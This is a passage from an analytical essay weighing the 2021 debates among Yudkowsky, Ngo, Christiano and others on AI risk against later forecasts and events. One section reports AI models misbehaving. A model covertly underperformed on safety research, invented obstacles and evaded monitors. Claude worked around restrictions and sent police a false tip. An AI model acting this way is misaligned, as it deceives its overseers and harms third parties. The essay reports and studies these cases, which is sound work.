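Yudkowsky's next big attempt to close inferential distances was a piece of software called Arbital. In 2014 he pitched the idea to the programmer Alexei Andreev, who turned him down, then changed his mind the following January. As Andreev describes the plan in *Arbital postmortem* (2018), each page would explain one concept and list the other pages that a reader had to understand first. The site would then work out a route through the pages for each reader, based on what that person already knew. For example, someone who wanted to learn Bayes' rule but had never come across odds would get a page on odds first.

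Arbital's founders mainly wanted to explain AI safety. But they thought a site only about that, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be widely accepted, so in 2016 they concentrated on mathematics. Andreev found that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics but almost nobody would write them. At its height Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Andreev thought the team spent far too long getting the prerequisite system to work on about 30 pages. Many people loved Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' rule, but Andreev couldn't tell whether the format had helped or Yudkowsky had just written it well.

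One mathematician the team had approached explained in the comments why he had contributed almost nothing. He didn't want his explanations to depend on other people's pages that he hadn't checked. He also found it tiring to imagine every possible reader, and would have been happier explaining logarithms to one person at a time. Not knowing the reader is a difficulty for the whole idea, because Yudkowsky advised explainers in his 2007 essay to start from what the audience already accepts, and the writer of a reusable page doesn't know who the audience is.

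The team relied on Yudkowsky for nearly every design decision, which slowed them down, so they took over the decisions and switched to building a site for voting on claims. Andreev burned out at the start of 2017, and his two colleagues left. He then tried to turn Arbital into a blogging platform for mathematicians, burned out again, and gave up at the end of the year.

So nobody found out whether the prerequisite system could have taught people about alignment. The articles on alignment survived because the LessWrong team, with MIRI's help, moved them to its own site (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). In *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (2025), the team picked out about twenty pages and ordered them so that readers wouldn't be missing any major prerequisites. It thought the articles deserved far more readers than they had found. Their limited readership could mean that most people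 had never had a proper chance to learn the concepts, though at least one of the moderates, Christiano, had seen plenty of Arbital because he wrote for it.

Andreev's experience may be better evidence than anything on the site. He needed about half a year of working with Yudkowsky to understand the whole plan for Arbital. He says Yudkowsky's ideas often seem confusing until you understand them, and then they are perfectly clear. That closely fits the pessimists' account of their concepts. But Andreev still disagreed with Yudkowsky after he understood the plan. He wanted to find users early, while Yudkowsky was confident that he could tell when they were building the right thing and wanted to bring in users once it was ready, a stage Arbital never reached.

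### The unpublished work with Cotra

During the first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky mentioned that he had been working with Ajeya Cotra on another explanation, of why there should be deep patterns of problem-solving that carry over from one task to another and why training is likely to find them. Ngo had been planning to ask about exactly this so that the ideas would be written down in public, and he said this mattered less if the work with Cotra was going to achieve that. Yudkowsky said the work had made him more reluctant to explain the same ideas in a chat.

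An hour and a half later, Ngo asked roughly when the work would come out and whether an outline would be useful in the meantime. Yudkowsky answered only the second question. He said an outline was plausibly useful but not something to attempt that day, and that as far as he knew, nothing like it existed online yet. He didn't want to send Ngo the draft even if Cotra agreed, because people reading the log wouldn't be able to follow the conversation.

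The explanation doesn't seem to have appeared since. That's a pity, because Cotra had spent more time than the other participants on this idea with Yudkowsky's help and could have said whether it changed her estimate.

### Scott Alexander finds his mistake

Scott Alexander talked to Yudkowsky in a chatroom in 2022 as a follow-up to the 2021 conversations. He began by saying that a child punished for stealing could learn "don't steal" or only "don't get caught stealing". Most children end up with some real aversion to stealing, so Alexander wondered why an AI shouldn't do the same.

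Yudkowsky answered that children are built to respond to this kind of upbringing. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but they need inherited machinery to do it, so putting another species somewhere cold won't necessarily make it grow fur. He then estimated how much machinery humans inherit for their brains. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, each storing two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. He guessed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain, leaving 7.5 megabytes. Evolution shaped that small program over millions of generations and each child then uses it to learn from experience, which is not how anyone trains neural networks.

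Alexander was still confused. He asked whether an engineer could take a network the size of a brain, give it the brain's structure and a child's experiences, and get the same result. He expected the answer to be yes, perhaps by definition. Yudkowsky thought the answer was so obviously no that he checked whether Alexander really meant the question. Six minutes after asking, Alexander found the problem himself. In humans, evolution and childhood are two kinds of learning that happen at different times and by different methods, while in an AI one method does both jobs at once. Yudkowsky agreed that this would explain the confusion. Alexander said he would have to revise all his thoughts on the subject by hand.

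This is the clearest case in any of the logs of someone discovering that he lacked a distinction and then acquiring it. Later, when Yudkowsky distinguished between a general AI that learns to play Minecraft and a narrow program that plays it well, Alexander said he might not have the right concepts to see why the difference mattered. The pessimists' explanation fits him quite well, at least on these points.

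It's less clear how much more worried Alexander should have been afterwards. The distinction removes one reason for hope, that AIs might pick up ethics as children do, but to be nearly certain of disaster you would also need to know what they will pick up instead. Alexander gave no probability before or after. Yudkowsky ended by hoping that Alexander would come back with more questions about what does happen inside an AGI.

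### Soares's exchanges with Carlsmith and Karnofsky

Soares instead commented on what other people had written. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published a report that split the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises and multiplied their probabilities. He estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to over 10% the next year. Soares thought this was far too low and sent him long comments.

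Carlsmith gave some weight to the possibility that AIs will more or less do what people train them to do. Soares guessed at his reasoning: natural selection failed to make humans care about spreading their genes, but it might have succeeded if it had been able to detect goals going astray and design clever training environments in response. Carlsmith said that something like this was part of his view, and that he didn't find evolution especially strong evidence about what happens when people are trying to avoid the problem. Soares had understood this part of Carlsmith's view, and they still disagreed. One reader who leaned towards Carlsmith was disappointed that they left it there. He found the pessimists' picture plausible, but said he couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test for someone more than 95% sure of it.

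Soares got further with Holden Karnofsky. In late 2022 he read drafts of Karnofsky's essays on AI risk and told him they left out one of the key difficulties. They discussed it at length on Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which they revised until both were reasonably happy with how it described the difficulty and their disagreement. Soares thought that training an AI to do research good enough to matter, including alignment research, would almost certainly make it dangerous without precautions that hardly anyone has ideas for. Karnofsky thought this could happen, but that it was much less likely under at least some ways of training.

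A commenter on Karnofsky's post explained one of the reasons for Soares's view. A good researcher who gets stuck asks why they wanted something and how else they could achieve that purpose. If you ask an AI with the same habit to work out corrigibility, and corrigibility as people first defined it turns out to be impossible, the AI will look for another way to get what it wants. If its real goal is only roughly the one you intended, it is likely to find loopholes exactly where the two goals differ.

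The same commenter gave this argument much less weight than Soares did, although he also expected Karnofsky's example of a training process to go badly. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he attributed the difference to their views of how research progresses. He said Soares thought progress depended mostly on noticing that your model is wrong and letting go of it, while he himself thought the slow part was finding a useful model among the enormous number of possible ones. They could presumably study the history of science to see who is right, and neither would need a new concept of consequentialism to do so.

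Karnofsky's summary is probably the best evidence in this record, because Soares approved it. Explanation also had modest success, since Karnofsky wanted to understand a difficulty that Soares thought he had missed, and by the end he could describe it. But Soares reports in *Truth and Advantage* (2023) that Karnofsky considered these issues somewhat beside the point of the essay he and Soares had started from, and that little about them reached the final draft.

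Christiano had a similar discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, who is much more pessimistic. Much of their disagreement turned out to be about money and time. Christiano expected alignment to get between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risk looked, and Alfour expected 1% to 5%. In Christiano's typical bad scenario, worry about the risk would lead to a delay of one or two years. Alfour doubted that researchers could do much with extra time or money, because it's so hard to get feedback on whether their work is any good.

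### The forecasters' experiment

The most careful test of whether explanation helps involved a different pair of groups, specialists and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together in 2022 for a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

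Alexander suggested an explanation similar to the pessimists'. He wrote that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, probably isn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second study, which the institute ran partly to check this. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The sceptics first read a series of Karnofsky's essays. The two groups argued on a forum for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views.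 Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with experts on AI risk.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

| Group | Median hours spent | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
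| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in these figures had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had taken the risk more seriously since GPT-4's release. Another lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which was the only one of the six changes that clearly came from new background knowledge.

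At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Each group's summary of the other side's arguments mostly matched what that side had written. The sceptics knew, for instance, that the concerned group was worried about instrumental convergence and commercial pressure on AI companies. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded they had moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persists because people haven't engaged with each other or don't understand each other's arguments.

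*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) contains an exception. The concerned group's list of arguments begins with the claim that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' version of that list omits this claim, although their own case begins with the claim that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong. The omission seems fairly important, but the argument may not have been central to the discussion, since the report quotes only one participant making it.

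Rosenberg and colleagues also admit that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. Yudkowsky cares about this deeper understanding, and Feynman's students would have done well in the survey without it. So the study is decent evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, but it barely tests the idea that they need years of practice.

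The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic said 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. Yet both groups expected that AI would probably surpass humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave fairly similar chances of AI doing humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. The groups then looked for questions that would settle the matter sooner. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

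Rosenberg and colleagues thought a difference in worldview lay behind this. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Ngo and Christiano criticised Yudkowsky for something similar.

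Readers disagreed about what to make of that. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who can point out that it has never happened. Another answered that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that one that fails to persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. The second reader has a point, but those records mostly come from questions that resolved within two years, and nobody has a record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

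The sceptics in this study gave much lower estimates than moderates such as Christiano. His 20% in 2022 would have put him comfortably among the concerned participants, although it was for losing control to AI, which isn't quite the same question. Nobody in the study finished above 55%, so Yudkowsky's near certainty wasn't represented either. The gap between the pessimists and the moderates may be larger than the gap between the moderates and the sceptics. Going from 0.12% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 200, while going from 20% to 99% multiplies them by about 400.

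It also isn't unusual for this kind of exercise to leave people's views unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had collaborated with their academic opponents. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had new results from their own experiments, while the forecasters were arguing about the end of the century. You don't need a special gap in concepts to explain why the forecasters didn't converge.

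### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for readers who know nothing about the subject. In a review carried by the podcast directory My Podcast Data, Stephen McAleese says the book's thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present techniques and understanding. The book follows the advice of the 2007 essay much better than the 2021 conversations did, because it starts from things most people already accept.

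The moderates weren't the book's intended readers, but their reactions are still useful. Buck Shlegeris, who used to work at MIRI, wrote that the first two parts were the best explanation available of the basic case for a general audience. He said he would happily recommend the book, but that it hadn't persuaded him of its thesis because it left out counterarguments he thought were crucial. He didn't say that he had misunderstood the argument before. If he had been missing a concept, you would expect the best explanation available to have helped at least a little. He wanted a reply to his objections.

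Yudkowsky and Soares had put a lot of further material online, including answers to common questions, so they responded to objections partly by explaining more. This is sensible when thousands of strangers ask the same things, but it's less likely to help with somebody like Shlegeris, who has known the standard answers for years.

The book did give critics something definite to criticise. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that people worried about AI share no standard argument or single text, so they took Yudkowsky as the central figure and replied to the book. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs with AI, and are far from moderate. In February 2026 McAleese, still dissatisfied with many of the reviews, went through the book's main arguments and the main replies again.

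## Have events since 2021 shown whose concepts predict better?

If one side understands minds better, it should also be better at predicting AI. The participants in the 2021 conversations made a fair number of forecasts, and five years is long enough to check some of them. Most were passing remarks in a chat, so it would be unfair to hold the participants to every word.

### Proving theorems

In the first log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo forecast that an AI trained only on theorems could become "extremely good" at proving them without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He said it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't "agentic" (didn't pursue goals of its own), though he acknowledged this could turn out to be wrong. He could imagine a shallow system proving the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorising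 a great many patterns and searching very deeply. But he rejected the idea that doing this has much in common with solving alignment.

AI has since become extremely good at proving theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared in November. Yudkowsky had been willing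 to believe that such a proof might come before the end of the world.

So Ngo was right about the ability. Nobody has tested the part about goals, because nobody built the AI he described. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof came from a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model, and the companies' leading models also write software and use websites. A pessimist can say that developers sought a narrow ability and got a broader one. A moderate can say that AI hasn't tried to take over the world, even though it now proves theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Both are right, but the proofs don't favour either Ngo or Yudkowsky, because the two had more or less agreed about theorem-proving.

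### The olympiad bet

Christiano was much keener than Yudkowsky to compare forecasts. In their logged discussion of November 2021, he said he expected "to outperform you on practically any category of predictions we can specify", but the two had great trouble specifying one. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he named a possible event, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano's view was about. He admitted to having the same problem, because on his own view the future is mostly unpredictable.

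They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students get nine hours over two days to solve six hard problems. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and said at least 16%. Christiano began at 4%, but raised his estimate to 8% after going through ten years of past problems and finding that four correct solutions are enough for gold more often than he had thought.

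The terms are in a post from February 2022 by Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits, and it could win in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano separately gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. No money was involved. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had:

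log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI did, Christiano would get log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI did, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none did.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of gold at the International Math Olympiad, although they took up to three days over some of the problems. In July 2025 general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the time limits, which was enough for gold. Traders on a public prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had argued about what would count, but under the market's rules it would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success. Christiano did, so Yudkowsky won.

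Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem held up better, though partly by luck. Neither model solved the sixth problem in 2025. In 2024, DeepMind solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants did, but Christiano's rule for picking the hardest problem happened to select the third.

He had also written in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Both changes are large and would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

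But the bet provided very little evidence about whose concepts are better. Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, and Yudkowsky won because he had given it a higher probability. Christiano called the bet a test of "a particular intuition I have about a field I haven't ever worked in". He thought it had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It also provided little evidence about whether AI progress is steady in crowded fields, because hardly anyone had been investing in theorem-proving. One reader admitted losing track of the underlying disagreement.

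Another reader put the chance of gold at 30%. When asked why, he said he just had an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. By the same formula, he scored log₂(0.30 / 0.08), or 1.9 bits, against Christiano. That was nearly twice Yudkowsky's score, so a forecaster could do very well on this question without a theory of minds.

### A point for Christiano

Yudkowsky had already lost a less formal contest. On 3 November 2021 he brought up EfficientZero, a new program that had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He understood that MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had trained on 200 million. If the result was as big as it looked, he wrote, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" that AI progress in serious fields is gradual.

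The gap turned out to be much smaller. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the best version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play as EfficientZero to do equally well. Christiano guessed that methods in this area had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, which would make another fourfold gain unremarkable. He also guessed that DeepMind hadn't been trying very hard at this task, and DeepMind soon published similar results. Holden Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky hadn't dropped the claim as soon as he saw the smaller estimate. Yudkowsky agreed that he should have paused there. On 26 November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point".

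He also argued, reasonably, that even if progress sometimes jumps, it looks smooth in most weeks, so Christiano should gain a little credit nearly all the time and Yudkowsky should gain a larger amount every year or two. On the olympiad figures, each result in Christiano's favour would be worth about an eighth of a bit, so it would take about eight of them to cancel one in Yudkowsky's favour. They would have needed dozens of forecasts with probabilities attached to find out who was ahead, and they agreed to hardly any.

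Christiano did give some quick forecasts for 2024 in the same log. He gave Tesla a one in three chance of having fully self-driving cars. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that Waymo would be operating in about half of the big American cities. He thought both unlikely, and neither happened. His median forecast was that machine translation would be about as good as a strong bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible, and that it would probably work for speech too. By 2024 language models could do roughly that, for much less than the cent a word he guessed. Yudkowsky had also thought this was within reach, because GPT-3 seemed to understand what it read well enough to translate it. Both were right again, which counts in favor of each as a forecaster but doesn't show whose concepts predict better.

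### Would AI speed up research before it was dangerous?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about the order of events. Christiano thought AI would be mediocre before it was great, and that the mediocre version would be "spectacularly valuable" for research, mostly on AI itself. His best guess was that this would start "years before the singularity", the point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to keep up. When they discussed AIs replacing the people who design robots, Yudkowsky said it sounded as if "the world is about to end or has already ended".

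Yudkowsky explained his view with an analogy to cheetahs. For millions of years, our ancestors grew more intelligent without becoming the fastest animals. By the time humans built cars, they had already taken over. An investor who cared only about speed would have kept funding cheetahs until it was far too late. In the same way, AGI might come from a line of research that had received little funding, because a small amount of general intelligence earns nothing.

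Christiano replied that the story leaves out the most important step, which is when AIs start helping the people who design robots. That mattered much more to him than when AIs would become better robots themselves. Evolution has no equivalent, because hominids never helped natural selection design better cheetahs. He also expected transformative AI to come from a field with much more work going into it than language models had in 2021.

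So far, events have matched Christiano's prediction on this better. Language models attracted enormous investment while they were still mediocre, and companies now use them to develop the next ones. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will be nearly useless for research until just before the end.

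But Yudkowsky hadn't quite told that story. In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky from 21 September 2021, he said he could imagine a period of three months or two years with "strange half-genius systems running around". That describes 2026 fairly well. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. He said only that there "may or may not" be such a period, though, so he deserves little credit for it.

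The pessimists could also point out that a success rate that doubles in seven months doesn't leave much time to use these systems for anything else. Christiano said "years", but how many depends on when the singularity comes. He is worried about this too, and has called expecting AI to take longer his most obvious past mistake. Yudkowsky made a similar admission in 2021, when he wrote that arguing with Hanson had left him "much too conservative about timelines".

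### Would it help with alignment too?

Faster research supports the moderates' view only if AI also speeds up alignment research. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that alignment was nothing like a particularly hard scientific problem, "except in the sense that it has science in it at all".

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, without mentioning that it was doing worse. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and the company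 didn't find the exact cause.

This is very bad news for the moderates' preferred plan. If AI helps less with safety than with capabilities, and hides this, then faster research makes the problem worse. It also supports the pessimists' general warning that you can train a system hard for one thing and get something else.

Yudkowsky's 2021 worry, about an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology, doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's drop very well, though. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the ability to do research doesn't automatically bring the problem with it. Researchers also caught the problem by experimenting on a system too weak to do much harm, which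 is how Christiano had hoped people would learn about such failures.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different problem, in which Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case a small version of Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police site marked the tip as spam.

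Soares's comparison of a good plan with a laser that refocuses in fog fits this fairly well, because Claude treated some of Anthropic's restrictions as obstacles to get around. But Soares was describing plans powerful enough to force history into a narrow band, and he expected a sharp change before AI could make them. Claude was doing ordinary tasks, and the failures were ordinary too. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A moderate would say this is an example of learning from early failures. A pessimist would ask what happens when a more capable model does the same thing and nobody can switch off its access.

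I would be wary of anyone who claimed either report as a victory.

### Cars, companions and governments

Yudkowsky's boldest forecast was about self-driving cars. On 5 September he said it wouldn't surprise him "in the least" if the world ended before anyone sold them on the mass market. When he and Ngo met again on 14 September, he went further: "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized." Two months later he added a note saying he had put this incautiously and suggesting that "expect" be replaced with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that".

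Waymo was already selling driverless rides near Phoenix in 2021, and it has since expanded to several other cities. If that counts as commercialising self-driving cars, the original forecast was already wrong when he made it. He was probably thinking of cars that ordinary people can buy, in which case the question may still be open. His correction matters more than the definition, because changing "I expect" to "I would not be surprised" left a claim that events could hardly prove wrong.

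Yudkowsky did better on AI companions. Ngo had asked him for the most impressive technology he expected to reach the market before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions that held "impressively humanlike conversations", because nobody would need a regulator's approval to release them. Character.AI opened to the public a year later and offered roughly that. The answer had surprised Ngo, who expected something more advanced, and he was also right. Companies now sell AI systems that write software and do research, so anime companions seem too modest a guess for the most impressive technology.

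Ngo's one clear success was his prediction that people would produce a very large amount of data that rewards AIs for following human instructions. Developers did this, and ChatGPT was one of the results. But Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was already testing models of this kind, so the prediction may not have required much foresight.

Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether governments would talk to each other about AI. He thought it more likely than not that a government such as the American or British one would prepare for AGI no better than it had prepared for pandemics before 2020. He said two governments somewhere might hold a discussion between two cabinet officials. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. It is a separate question whether such talks amount to better preparation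 than the pandemic plans of 2019, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that those plans looked impressive too.

### Forecasts too vague to score

Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", meaning bigger networks of the same kind, would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. OpenAI has now released a GPT-6, but the forecast is still hard to judge because people disagree about what would count as AGI and developers did more than stack layers. They also used a great deal of reinforcement learning and trained models to reason at length before answering.

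That last change seems to support Yudkowsky. He had pointed out that MuZero could use more computing power to think harder, but GPT-3 couldn't, and he expected a dangerous AI to have this ability. Language models now have it. But he also suspected that systems that "look differently" would end the world before the GPT series came close to superintelligence, and today's leading models are descendants of GPT-3. You could honestly judge him right or wrong here.

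Several other forecasts have the same trouble:

- **Less than five years.** Yudkowsky gave this as the time between roughly human AGI and AI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up. If the clock started with GPT-4 in March 2023, it runs out in March 2028, but nobody agreed on when to start it. The surest way to check the other end would be to turn the AI up.
- **Sufficiently superhuman.** He said that AIs which become "sufficiently superhuman" at some task are extremely liable to generalise to taking over the world, more slowly for theorem-proving than for most things. He never said how superhuman was sufficient, so the proofs of 2026 can't count against him.
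- **A lot of space.** Ngo expected "a lot of space" between human intelligence and the level at which AIs would decide to take over. He didn't say how to measure it either.
- **Two strawberries.** Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries, identical down to their cells, without the world ending. Nobody has, but the moderates hadn't said that anyone would by now.
- **Economic growth.** He expected world GDP to stay on its old trend until the end. It has so far, but in early 2022 Christiano gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, so he wasn't expecting a boom by 2026.

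Soares tried to sharpen the disagreement. He suggested that Yudkowsky was confident there would be no "half-capable" stage between systems that memorise shallow patterns and dangerous planners, or at least that humanity wouldn't pass through it slowly. Ngo's hopes depended on that stage, because people could use it to practise alignment. Yudkowsky answered that such a stage was "allowed", and that he couldn't complain if it happened. In November he added a slightly more definite statement to the log, that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" if people spent five years with systems that could dramatically increase world GDP and used them to do so. No AI has dramatically increased world GDP yet, so those five years haven't started.

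## Can the diagnosis be tested, or does it protect itself from refutation?

Forecasts about AI test the pessimists' theory of minds. The diagnosis should be easier to test because it is about people, and we can check what Richard Ngo understands, for example, without waiting for a superintelligence. But a determined defender could explain away any result, by saying that a moderate who objects lacks the concept and that one who explains it correctly but still objects has only learned the words.

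A claim is self-sealing if its defenders count every objection to it as further evidence for it. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described an example in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof that the accused woman was guilty, but it also took a good life as proof, because witches supposedly tried to seem virtuous. Yudkowsky used Spee's example in an essay in the Sequences to teach readers that an observation can support a claim only if the opposite observation would have counted against it. He therefore knew about this mistake, but he could still have made it.

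### Protection from inside and outside a theory

Philosophers who study pseudoscience distinguish between protection from refutation that is part of a theory and arguments that its defenders add from outside. Freud's psychoanalysis is protected by its own claim that the unconscious resists painful truths, which means that a patient who angrily rejects the analyst's interpretation may be confirming it. A homeopath who says that all his critics take money from drug companies is adding an argument from outside, because he could drop the accusation and still believe in homeopathy.

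Yudkowsky's case that alignment is hard mostly doesn't depend on his diagnosis of why Ngo disagrees. The arithmetic of the shutdown button is the same whatever Ngo understands, so alignment could be as hard as Yudkowsky thinks even if the diagnosis is wrong. Showing that the diagnosis can't be tested therefore wouldn't reduce the danger from AI.

The premise that conversation can't convey the concepts is the part of the diagnosis most like Freud's resistance, because it leads you to expect arguments to fail. Near the end of the first session in Ngo and Yudkowsky's log, Yudkowsky said he could spend the rest of his life arguing with people who know too little to rule out some way of aligning an AI. He added that this is "predictably how conversations go in possible worlds where the Earth is doomed". He is right, but you would expect the same conversations in a world where alignment is moderately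 hard and his arguments aren't good enough, so you can't tell from them which world you live in.

Yudkowsky suggested asking the optimist what knowledge, rather than ignorance, makes them think alignment should be doable. Ngo called this a fair point, but thought that talking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". The question is a good one for someone who is confident of success, but Ngo had said he was unsure, and he could be unsure without knowing that alignment would work.

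### Warning the audience about objections

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes a way of protecting a belief before anyone attacks it. A speaker makes a claim and warns the listener that other people will offer evidence against it. The speaker intends the warning to suggest that this evidence is misleading or already taken into account, not to make the listener more cautious.

Begby argues that if you have good reason to take someone's word for a claim, you also have good reason to trust their assessment of the evidence, and therefore their warning that you will meet contrary evidence. When that evidence arrives, you expect it, and it hardly changes your mind. Begby compares this to inoculation in a chapter with the same title, *Evidential Preemption*, in his book on prejudice. He thinks manipulators can use it to prepare an audience for misinformation, but that not everyone who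 uses it is a manipulator. People often can't sort through complicated evidence by themselves. A teacher helps her pupils if she tells them that they will find online videos of wheels that seem to turn for ever, and that there is a battery in the base.

Yudkowsky gave warnings like this to Ngo and to later readers of the logs. He compared his opponents to inventors of perpetual motion machines at 11:06 on 8 September 2021, nearly four hours before Ngo said that he relied too much on one abstraction. On 12 September he wrote that people outside MIRI occasionally publish papers claiming to have solved the shutdown problem. He said that MIRI had already considered and dismissed all these solutions, and that the people proposing them hadn't understood the basic difficulties. Someone who believes this has a reason to dismiss the next such paper without reading it. Yudkowsky may have been right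 about every paper he had in mind, but he didn't name any, so readers couldn't check.

Butzer (2024) argues in *Against Evidential Preemption* that a warning that others will disagree gives you no extra reason to dismiss them. If you ask a stranger the time and she says, "Other people may tell you it's four o'clock, but I'm telling you it's two," you should trust her less than if she had just said two, because you now know that somebody disagrees with her. If a professor of constitutional law warns you that people will defend a Supreme Court decision she thinks is wrong, you can reasonably ignore the defenses you later hear in a bar. But you could have ignored them without the warning, because she knows more about the law than the people in the bar. If an equally eminent professor says the decision was right, the first professor's warning doesn't entitle you to dismiss him.

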